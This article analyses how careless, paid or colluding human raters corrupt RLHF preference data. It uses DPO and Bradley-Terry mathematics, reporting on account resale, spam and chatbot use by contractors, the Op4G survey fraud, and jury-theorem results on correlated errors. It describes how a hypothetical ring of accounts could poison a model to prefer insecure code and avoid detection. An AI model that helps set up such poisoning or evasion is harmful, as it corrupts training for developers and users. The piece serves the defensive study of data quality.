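# Colluding and independent bad raters in human feedback for AI training

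## How raters' judgements train a model, and the ways raters can be bad

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. People compare answers a model has written, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear. These raters are mostly paid contractors working through online platforms, and some of them rate badly. They get tired, click at random to collect the fee, or want the model to behave a certain way. Developers have several ways to limit the effect of bad ratings, but most compare raters with one another, which becomes unreliable when the bad raters act together.

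### From a judgement to a changed model

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, includes a prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. One model's answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other model's answer says in 53 words that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this case as an example of raters disagreeing about length. If a rater picks the short answer, that choice produces a preference pair, which contains the prompt, the two answers and a label marking the chosen one. "Rater" here means the account that submits the choice, since one person may hold several accounts and several people may share one.

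In the older form of RLHF, the developer collects many thousands of pairs and trains a reward model on them, a second network that gives any answer a score. To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

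Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers the first. The hidden score of an answer is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 higher than the other wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

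Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. Solved for $r$, that equation expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

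$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset $D$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for $y$, and it is above 1 when training has made $y$ more probable. $\beta$ is a positive number, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Lowering the loss raises $\rho$ for the winning answer relative to $\rho$ for the losing one.

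A pair of answers changes the model more when the model's current scores disagree more strongly with the rater's label. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary to stop the model from degenerating, but it can give a wrong label more influence than a correct one. If the model already scores the better answer 2 points higher, a correct label carries a weight of 0.12 and a reversed one 0.88, so the reversed label has about seven times the effect.

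Training can also amplify small shifts in raters' preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which some influence on the raters moves the share who prefer one answer from 50% to 53%. The gap between the two answers' fitted scores then grows from zero to about 0.12. At the ideal optimum, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, or more than three when $\beta = 0.1$. The figure is only an illustration, because real training has to fit many pairs at once and does not reach the ideal optimum.

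Neither formula has a symbol for the rater. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all raters share one hidden preference mechanism. A label from a careful specialist and one from someone clicking at random enter the loss in the same way, unless somebody removes or reweights one of them first.

### How many raters see a pair, and what operators know about them

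Often only one rater judges a given comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the developers split every ranking into all its possible pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, so one inattentive ranking could put dozens of related errors into the data. Because pairs from the same ranking are related, the reward model also overfitted after a single pass when the developers shuffled the pairs as though they were separate observations.

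Other projects pay a panel of several raters to judge the same pair. MultiPref has four per pair, two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the subject, from a pool of 227. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 samples, used three to five per pair and more than 6,400 raters in all. It kept only the three labels that agreed most and averaged them. Panels remain uncommon enough that *ResponseRank* (2025), an experiment on MultiPref, draws one of the four labels at random and ignores the rest to imitate typical RLHF data. In many open datasets, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each rater judges a different set of answers, so there is no overlap to compare.

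The companies that run the labelling collect a lot of information about their raters. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that closed in September 2026, attached a worker ID to every answer, along with the times when the worker accepted and submitted the task, as its developer guide, *Retrieving results*, shows. Newer platforms can collect much more. Outlier, where people do paid work on AI training, may ask for a phone number, postal address, education and work history, and sometimes a government ID and location, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows it to keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a rater last uses the service. The *Privacy Policy* of Meridial, another platform, allows it to record the worker's whole screen, partly to prevent fraud, and to use the camera to check who is working.

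Outside researchers see hardly any of this. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a preference dataset usually contains prompts, answers, a label and often a timestamp. It only sometimes includes rater IDs, and records of who received which task are mostly missing. When Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how reliable individual raters were, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, they found that many open datasets release no rater identities. MultiPref included IDs, but HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, did not, so they treated each label's position in the list as if it were a separate rater, which gave them six. Those six positions may differ in useful ways on average, but they could not reveal a group of accounts working together.

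Privacy is one reason for the gap. The makers of Community Alignment, a dataset from 3,603 raters in five countries, wanted data that nobody could trace to an individual (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) distinguishes four levels of detail that a dataset can include: one final label, the spread of labels, each rater's labels under a pseudonym, and those labels with background information, which is tricky to share responsibly. The third level would be enough for outsiders to compare one account's answers with another's. Habit is probably another reason. A developer who only plans to use the losses above needs only the winner of each comparison, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both originally released only combined labels. Companies have also become more secretive. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*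 (2025) cites an analysis showing that after 2022 the makers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training.

### Two questions about a bad rater

Bad raters differ in their motives and, separately, in how their answers depend on other people's. Some are merely careless. Others want the pay, and the standard case is the spammer, who gives answers that carry no information about the item just to collect the fee. A third kind wants to change the model and may read every answer very carefully.

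The second question depends on whether raters' errors are independent. Errors are independent if, once we know the right answer, learning that one rater made a mistake doesn't help us predict whether another made it too. Raters' errors may be dependent because they collude, which means copying each other or agreeing on answers in advance, whether for pay or to change the result. Raters who never meet can also make dependent errors if they rely on the same thing, such as one AI tool. Or the raters may be Sybil accounts, which are several accounts that one person or group controls and presents as different people. A ring is any set of accounts that answer in coordination, through collusion or Sybil control.

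Hypothetical examples of the combinations that matter:

| | Careless | After pay | Out to change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate** | A tired rater misreads a long answer | A spammer clicks at random | A rater always prefers the answer that recommends his employer's product |
| **Copying or agreeing** | An unsure rater adopts a colleague's choice | Members of a chat group post their choices so that only one of them has to read | Activists agree to mark down answers critical of their cause |
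| **Sharing an influence** | Raters skim, and all favour the longer answer | Raters paste both answers into the same chatbot and submit its pick | Followers of one online campaign each decide, without contact, to punish refusals |
| **One controller** | (rarely matters) | One person runs ten accounts and collects ten fees for one reading | Thirty accounts prefer insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain software library |

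Each account in the bottom row may look like an ordinary rater when an operator inspects it alone. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of more than 250 papers, accordingly lists freedom from collusion as a property of groups rather than of individual workers.

The middle and right-hand columns differ in where the damage falls. A spammer does not care which answer wins, so random clicks mostly add noise to the training signal. Someone who wants insecure code is pushing the model towards a particular result, and has every reason to build a good record by answering honestly on the thousands of pairs where the library never comes up. A paid ring falls between the two. Its members are not aiming for any particular result, but if the one person who reads the answers gets a pair wrong, they all get it wrong. On a five-rater panel like those of Wang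 and colleagues, three members who submitted the same score would also supply the three labels that agreed most, so their score would become the average.

A shared influence is the easiest kind of link between raters to overlook, because it needs no dishonesty. Two spammers who have never met and who both always click the left-hand answer will make exactly the same errors if the platform shows everyone the answers in the same order. Shuffling the order separately for each rater fixes this, but it doesn't help when raters all come to favour longer answers. A shared chatbot is worse, because its biases are more complex. GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers, as Wang and colleagues note, so raters who consult it would all adopt that preference. Their project allowed internet searches but banned language-model tools. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a still less visible influence. Raters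 who work for the same vendor, under the same strain and with the same distressing material, might all come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. This remains a hypothesis, and nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgements correlate within such groups.

### Disagreement that is nobody's fault

The rater who preferred the 53-word answer about necklaces and the rater who preferred the 356-word one can both be doing the job properly. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after setting aside pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while mistakes in the answers contributed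 to 14% and 24% respectively. Vague prompts and differing views on when a model should refuse accounted for many others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not rater error. That seems mostly right, though their method cannot rule out the possibility that bad rating is common. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the answers, and when two answers differ in length, a random click on the shorter one looks the same as a preference for brevity.

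Honest raters also disagree with themselves. PRISM is a dataset of preference scores from many countries. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median rater in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they judged. An operator who dismissed raters for inconsistency would lose many who had done nothing wrong.

What counts as a fault in a rater depends on why the developer is using raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact (including what the public thinks), or have authority to decide as a representative sample of the people affected. InstructGPT mostly fits the first, and its developers used agreement with their own rankings to select contractors.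 For that purpose, a rater who keeps departing from the designers' choices is doing the task wrong. Community Alignment's raters were instructed to rely solely on their own opinion, so a lone dissenter there has made no error. A rater can still cheat on such a task by submitting insincere opinions or by submitting one opinion through several accounts.

Disagreement with other raters is therefore not a reliable sign of a bad rater. A minority with a shared culture or set of values will dissent on the same pairs and in the same direction, and so will a ring of colluding raters. An operator who treats the two groups alike must either discard honest judgements or keep the ring's. Filtering out disagreement also makes a dataset look better. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), which they credit partly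 to dropping outlying labels and pairs with large disagreements. A ring whose members vote alike would also raise kappa.

Contested pairs also give a ring the most influence for its effort. Huang and colleagues point out that existing methods commonly treat a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. If four honest raters split evenly over the necklace answers, a fifth account controlled by the ring decides the label, and its vote doesn't look unusual.

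## How raters in real labelling pools come to act together

A ring needs accounts before it can cast votes, and accounts are easy to find for sale. Business Insider, in *AI training is booming*, counted at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to real and fake accounts with AI training companies. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters pointed them out. The training companies ban reselling accounts, but supposedly verified ones stayed on sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram.

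### The trade in accounts

People trade accounts because the same work pays different amounts in different countries. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, bases pay on customary wages where the rater lives, so someone in Kenya can earn far more through an account registered in Canada or Spain. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how two reporters for the German non-profit went undercover in the groups where people buy, sell and share such accounts.

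The reporters first posed as a resident of Spain. A man calling himself Felix, who had a Kenyan phone number, wanted to open an Outlier account in the resident's name. He asked for an address and phone number and began the registration through a residential proxy, a service that makes a visitor appear to connect from an ordinary home. Commercial virtual private networks (VPNs) also hide a user's location, but platforms can block them because their internet addresses are well known, while those of homes are harder to pick out. The reporters stopped after Outlier texted the Spanish number and asked for a photo ID, so they showed how sellers recruit identities but not whether the finished account would have passed the check. Felix said he got ten accounts a day ready for work, but his word is the only evidence for that figure.

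Buying an account turned out to be harder. A seller asked $70 for one that supposedly earned $35 an hour. The reporters paid, then paid $30 more for a "fraud extension" that he said they needed. He then demanded another $50 and never handed over the password. Some sellers are evidently swindling buyers, so the number of adverts is a poor guide to how many accounts have been sold.

The reporters also posed as the owner of an account and offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya got in touch. One said he had been using an account whose Canadian owner gave him half the earnings. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, which showed dates, project names and the address of the proxy.

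In arrangements like these, one person usually works each account, but it isn't the person who registered it. That is a problem for a project that wants Italian opinions, and it exposes confidential material to unknown people, but the labels aren't necessarily bad or coordinated. The man with the Canadian account said that Outlier suspends people for poor work, so he had good reason to be careful.

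Mugo, another of the six, said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He did not know how the company had spotted them, but he was sure it was not through the proxies. If he was telling the truth, one organiser held enough accounts to fill eight five-rater panels, and Outlier's fraud detection caught them. Internal documents reported by Business Insider make his story more plausible, since they show that Scale AI has struggled for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also monitors behaviour in real time. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

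None of this proves that accounts under one controller ever judged the same pair. If a platform assigned raters to panels at random, such accounts would seldom share a panel in a large pool. With 40 of them in a pool of 6,400, about the size of the one behind HelpSteer3-Preference, two or more would be on the same five-rater panel about once in 2,700 panels. In a pool of 400, this would happen about once in 12 panels. But real assignment can be far from random, because raters may choose their own tasks and tell each other which to choose.

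### Forums and shared work

Clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a list of separate worker IDs and could not tell which workers knew each other. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) studied Mechanical Turk and three other platforms through surveys and 118 interviews in India. Workers helped each other open accounts and avoid scams, shared news of good tasks and reputable clients, and helped each other with the work itself. Gray and colleagues see this mostly as people replacing what an ordinary workplace would have given them, and little of it looks like cheating. But if two friends discuss a difficult item and both submit the answer they settled on, the client receives one judgement under two IDs.

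In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) measured how common such contact was. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to invent a nickname, exchange nicknames with other workers they knew, and enter the ones they received on a shared map. Because a worker needed someone's nickname to add a link, nearly every link should reflect real communication. Over about a month in 2015, 10,354 workers took part, probably most of those active at the time. Of these, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one link. The typical connected worker had two links, but one had 321. A single network contained 994 of the connected workers, all linked directly or through other workers. The next largest had 49 members.

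The true share of connected workers was probably higher than 13.4%, since some who talk to each other may not have bothered to swap nicknames. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that the figure could be too high, because the task itself may have prompted some workers to make contact for the first time. They measured communication and did not check whether workers copied answers. A dataset of workers who admitted colluding gives more direct evidence of copying.

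The map contained 5,268 links, so two workers picked at random had about one chance in 10,000 of being in direct contact. A random panel of five contains ten possible pairs, so the chance that any two members were in contact was about one in 1,000. But workers did not arrive at tasks at random. About 59% used at least one forum, and one of the most active, a section of Reddit, existed mainly to share links to well-paid tasks. Workers were also more likely to be in contact if they lived in the same country and preferred the same kinds of task. Posting a link to a new rating job would therefore have drawn in people who knew each other, raising the chance that two members of a panel were in contact above one in 1,000.

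The labelling companies that now supply much of the data for RLHF mostly assign work themselves, which should make it harder for friends to gather on one task. But this also lets a single bad decision by a company put hundreds of bad raters on the same task.

### Spam in Scale AI's programme for Google

Something like this reportedly happened at Scale AI in a programme called Bulba Experts, whose contractors helped to train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts the findings of *Inc.* magazine, which obtained internal documents and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with work labelled as spam in the documents, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. The work often called for advanced degrees, but former workers said that nobody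 checked whether contractors had them. Many spammers were still paid, and some whom the company caught came back by using a VPN. A former manager recalled that the department that assigned contractors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, where they spammed every task.

Scale AI's spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because spam can overwhelm reviewers without reaching customers. It is not known how much of the spam, if any, ended up in Google's training data.

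The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and Landymore's account does not indicate that the 800 knew each other or agreed on their answers. Much of the spam was also written text rather than a choice between two answers. Still, unconnected spammers can do some of the same damage as a colluding group. If most of the people in a queue submit spam, honest raters will be outnumbered on many of its panels, and a method that compares raters with each other will have little good work to compare against.

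Scale AI's attempts to stop the spam may have helped the trade in accounts. Memos told managers to refuse or remove contractors from certain countries, including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, had employed many people in Kenya before it shut down there in March 2024. Those workers had the skills but no legitimate way to use them, and AlgorithmWatch suggests this is why so many of those who answered its advert were Kenyan. A country ban removes careful workers along with careless ones, and gives both a reason to rent an account held by someone in another country.

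Scale AI also ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through public Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. These included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on another Business Insider investigation. Raters who share such a link may simply become better at the job, but a ring could use the same manual to make its answers look competent.

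### Many raters using one chatbot

Scale AI's spammers used GPT because it was the quickest way to produce something that looked like work, and contractors have kept using AI since. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. On one project, contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users. The rules forbid them to use AI, and two of the three said that companies had dismissed people for it. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another had used AI and shared what appeared to be the resulting termination letter. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

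Cox's evidence shows that the practice exists and that companies dismiss people for it. It does not show how common the practice is, which tools the contractors used, or whether their ratings were any worse as a result. A rater who lacks the knowledge for a task might well do better with a chatbot's help.

But raters who consult the same chatbot also take on the same biases, whether or not they have ever met. A chatbot's answers vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, so five such raters may not all vote the same way, but their votes will still be biased in the same direction. When they do agree, the operator sees five accounts in five places choosing the same answer and concludes that the pair was easy. Checks on identity and location would find nothing wrong, because the accounts belong to five different people. If the raters used different chatbots, their errors would match less closely,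 but only to the extent that the chatbots' biases differ.

Operators have trouble catching contractors who use AI to do their work. At Scale AI, supervisors were advised to run suspicious entries through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text. But according to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI projects are told to avoid all such programs because they are unreliable. These reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI models and very fast work, and they don't tell contractors their reasons, so that contractors can't learn what to hide. Wording and punctuation help only when a contractor has written something. When a rater just picks one of two answers, speed is the main clue left, and the rater can hide it by waiting before clicking.

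### A supplier that organised the fraud

In market research, prosecutors allege that one supplier ran a ring itself. Op4G, short for "Opinions for Good", was a New Hampshire company that charged clients to survey its panel of people. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (2025), alleges that three of Op4G's senior leaders decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating answers. The office says that they and others recruited people they called "ants", who posed as ordinary respondents for a nominal fee, and that some of the defendants filled in large numbers of surveys themselves. It says they moved the operation to a new company, Slice, in about 2018.

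Three defendants had pleaded guilty by March 2026, according to the same office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*. The office also reported that the two companies had billed over $10 million for work that contained fraudulent data, and that in later years about 90% of their revenue came from false data. A fourth defendant pleaded guilty in August, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026), and investigators allege at least 64 victims, including Google and Seattle Children's Hospital.

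The ants received instructions on how to answer eligibility screening questions, how long to spend on a survey so as not to seem rushed, and how to hide their locations with VPNs. Each of these instructions would have defeated a check that looks at one respondent at a time. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* reports that the companies also often mixed the ants' answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". The scheme ended after about a decade because of a whistleblower, a chief operating officer who had joined Op4G in 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later.

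One client, the psychologist David Victorson, had used Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the data was real but that nobody could know how badly his own was affected, so he collected all of it again. His main findings held up and the numbers changed only slightly. Another team, which had studied social media and young adults with cancer, lost confidence in its conclusions and asked the journal to retract the paper. Victorson's result is a single case, but it fits the ants' incentives. They needed to look like plausible respondents and had nothing to gain from pushing a survey towards any particular answer. The published instructions cover screening, timing and location, so the ants may well have answered the survey questions independently.

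An AI developer who buys preference pairs is in much the same position as Victorson, although the charges concern surveys, and labelling companies do different work under different checks. The supplier knows who the raters are and where they log in from, while the buyer typically receives labels. If the supplier is committing the fraud, the supplier's own fraud detection doesn't protect the buyer.

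### Money and sabotage

The account sellers, the Scale AI spammers and the ants all wanted money, and none of these investigations found a paid ring steering a deployed model towards a chosen result. That is weak evidence that no such ring exists, because the reporters and prosecutors followed payments and accounts and did not examine how any model behaved. The account trade suggests that a ring would be cheap to set up. At the $70 that AlgorithmWatch's dishonest seller first asked, the thirty accounts in the earlier example of a group promoting insecure code would cost $2,100, if the buyer could find a seller who delivered. Keeping the accounts would be harder, because the group's members would have to rate well enough, and differently enough from each other, to avoid what happened to Mugo.

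The closest thing to deliberate steering in these reports is one person acting alone. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That is a reasonable guess if the others are not making the same choices.

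## Why averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones

The contractor who sabotaged ratings expected hundreds of other raters to outweigh the sabotaged ratings. The mathematics behind that expectation goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority of jurors reaches the right verdict. His answer is encouraging but holds only if the jurors' errors are independent.

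### Majorities of independent raters

Suppose each rater on a panel of $n$ picks the better answer with probability $p$, their errors are independent, and $n$ is odd, so there are no ties. The majority is right with probability

$$M_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If raters make errors independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority vote of a panel of three is right 89.6% of the time, a panel of five 94.2% and a panel of eleven 98.8%.

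To see why extra raters help, add two to a panel of $n = 2m+1$. They can change the result only if the original panel was one vote away from the opposite decision. If $m$ of its members were right, two correct newcomers rescue the panel. If $m+1$ were right, two mistaken newcomers spoil it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the gain:

$$M_{n+2} - M_n = \binom{n}{m}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

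The last factor is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. If raters are better than chance, their majority vote therefore becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If they are worse than chance, the vote becomes less accurate as the panel grows.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a standard bound on how fast the majority's error rate falls as the panel grows. If $n$ independent raters are each right with probability $p > 1/2$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. By this bound, about 1,400 raters who are each right only 55% of the time are enough to bring the error down to one in a thousand. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors than a simple majority when raters are independent and equally accurate, and neither answer is more likely beforehand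 to be the better one.

All of this assumes that one answer is better. For the necklace answers, there may be no fact about which is better, only a share of people who prefer each. Averaging is still useful because a larger independent sample estimates that share more precisely.

Raters who never communicate can still make the same errors, for example when they use the same chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of jurors who vote in secret but have heard the same witnesses. If one juror is wrong, the testimony was probably misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

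### How many independent raters a group is worth

A correlation, $r$, measures how strongly two raters' errors go together (it has nothing to do with the score $r(x,y)$ of an answer). It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same pairs. Let $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ be the variance of one rater's error, counted as 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one. If every two raters have the same correlation, the share of wrong votes on a panel, $\bar{X}$, has variance

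$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\Big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+(n-1)r\Big]$$

The first term in the middle expression comes from the raters' separate errors, and the second from the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of raters. A panel of independent raters would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. We can therefore ask how many independent raters would give as steady a result as the correlated panel:

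$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 100 raters and a correlation of $r = 0.1$ between their errors, the effective number of independent raters is $100/10.9$, or about 9. Adding 900 more raters raises it only to 9.9. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation no panel is equivalent to more than ten independent raters. Small panels lose proportionally less, with five raters equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones.

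Even a correlation of 0.1 takes a fair amount of copying to produce. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) considers voters who each follow one shared source with probability $\pi$ and otherwise judge for themselves. If the source is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is $r = \pi^2$, because the votes are linked only when both voters follow the source on the same item. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that each rater follows the shared source about 32% of the time. If raters all pasted half of their pairs into the same chatbot, their correlation would be 0.25, and averaging any number of them would reduce error no more than averaging four independent raters.

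If raters secretly consulted chatbots, using different ones would only partly reduce their shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8% and well below the roughly 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On 1,000 preference pairs, the nine were again equivalent to about two independent judges. Models from different developers were nearly as correlated as models from the same one. On this evidence, nine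 raters who secretly consulted nine different chatbots would give an operator only about two independent opinions. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may behave differently.

Kohli estimated that people did better, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate assumes people are interchangeable and draws their labels from the overall distribution of labels for each item, so the correlation comes from more people mislabeling some items than others. It cannot show whether particular people copied each other.

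The effective number also has a limitation that is easy to miss. It describes how much the vote share varies, but the majority goes wrong only if the share of correct votes falls below one half. Imagine two pools of raters who are right 75% of the time on average:

- In the first, raters are right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest.
- In the second, they are right about 81% of the time on most pairs, but only 40% of the time on the remaining 15.5%, perhaps because a longer answer misleads them.

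The correlation is 0.12 in both pools, so neither can ever be worth more than about eight independent raters. Yet a large enough panel from the first pool gets every pair right, because its raters always do better than chance. A large panel from the second gets 15.5% of pairs wrong, and adding raters only makes those mistakes more certain. Aksu proves in general that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make its members less accurate than chance. If correlation never makes them less accurate than chance, the majority still converges on the right answer, but more slowly.

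### What a ring gains by coordinating

Suppose a ring controls 20% of the accounts in a large pool and always votes for the worse answer, while everyone else always picks the better one. If the platform draws panels of five at random, the ring wins whenever it has at least three seats:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8 + 0.2^5 = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 5.8\%$$

If we replace the ring with ordinary raters who each err independently 20% of the time, a panel of five is still right 94.2% of the time. In both pools, each of the five votes has a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of the other four, so the ring's members gain nothing by agreeing on their answers.

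The damage is worse if honest raters also make mistakes, though still not because of coordination. If the other 80% of the pool errs a fifth of the time, each vote has a 36% chance of being wrong, and 25% of panels reach the wrong result. Larger panels fix this only when the pool has a reliable majority, meaning that honest, informative raters outnumber those who push the other way. Counting honest accounts doesn't quite establish such a majority, because honest raters can be wrong too. If they are right 80% of the time, a ring that always votes wrong needs only 37.5% of the pool to reduce the chance that a vote is correct to 50%.

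Coordination starts to matter when the ring's votes are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In a ring that only wants to be paid, one person might flip a coin for each pair and have all the ring's accounts submit the result. The same number of unconnected spammers flipping their own coins would cast as many wrong votes on average. If everyone else is accurate, the spammers give each seat a 10% chance of a wrong vote and spoil 0.9% of panels. The ring is wrong on half of the pairs and spoils 5.8% of panels on those, or 2.9% overall. Copying therefore more than triples the damage, even though the ring doesn't intend any. It also creates a correlation of 0.11 between the seats, which makes five seats equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

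A ring gains much more if its members can choose their tasks. A thousand panels of five have 5,000 seats, and a ring with 20% of the pool fills about 1,000 of them. Under random assignment, it wins a majority on about 58 panels. If its members can choose their panels, as workers on Mechanical Turk could, they can put exactly three accounts on each of 333 panels and outvote the other two raters, however accurate those two are.

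Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, consider three workers of equal accuracy. If two of them always submit the same label, majority voting always accepts it, even when the two are guessing. Song and colleagues add that colluders may cooperate on only some tasks to avoid detection, and that two honest experts will also give identical labels most of the time.

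Finally, coordination lets raters share a target. Thirty saboteurs with different dislikes will mostly hinder one another, while the thirty accounts promoting insecure code for one software library can put all their wrong votes on the same few pairs.

### The same number of wrong labels, spread out or concentrated

Training a reward model on the finished labels is a second form of averaging. It matters a great deal when only one rater sees each pair, because no other averaging takes place.

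Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters would prefer the better answer, and something reverses each label at random with probability $e$. The share of recorded labels that favour the better answer becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

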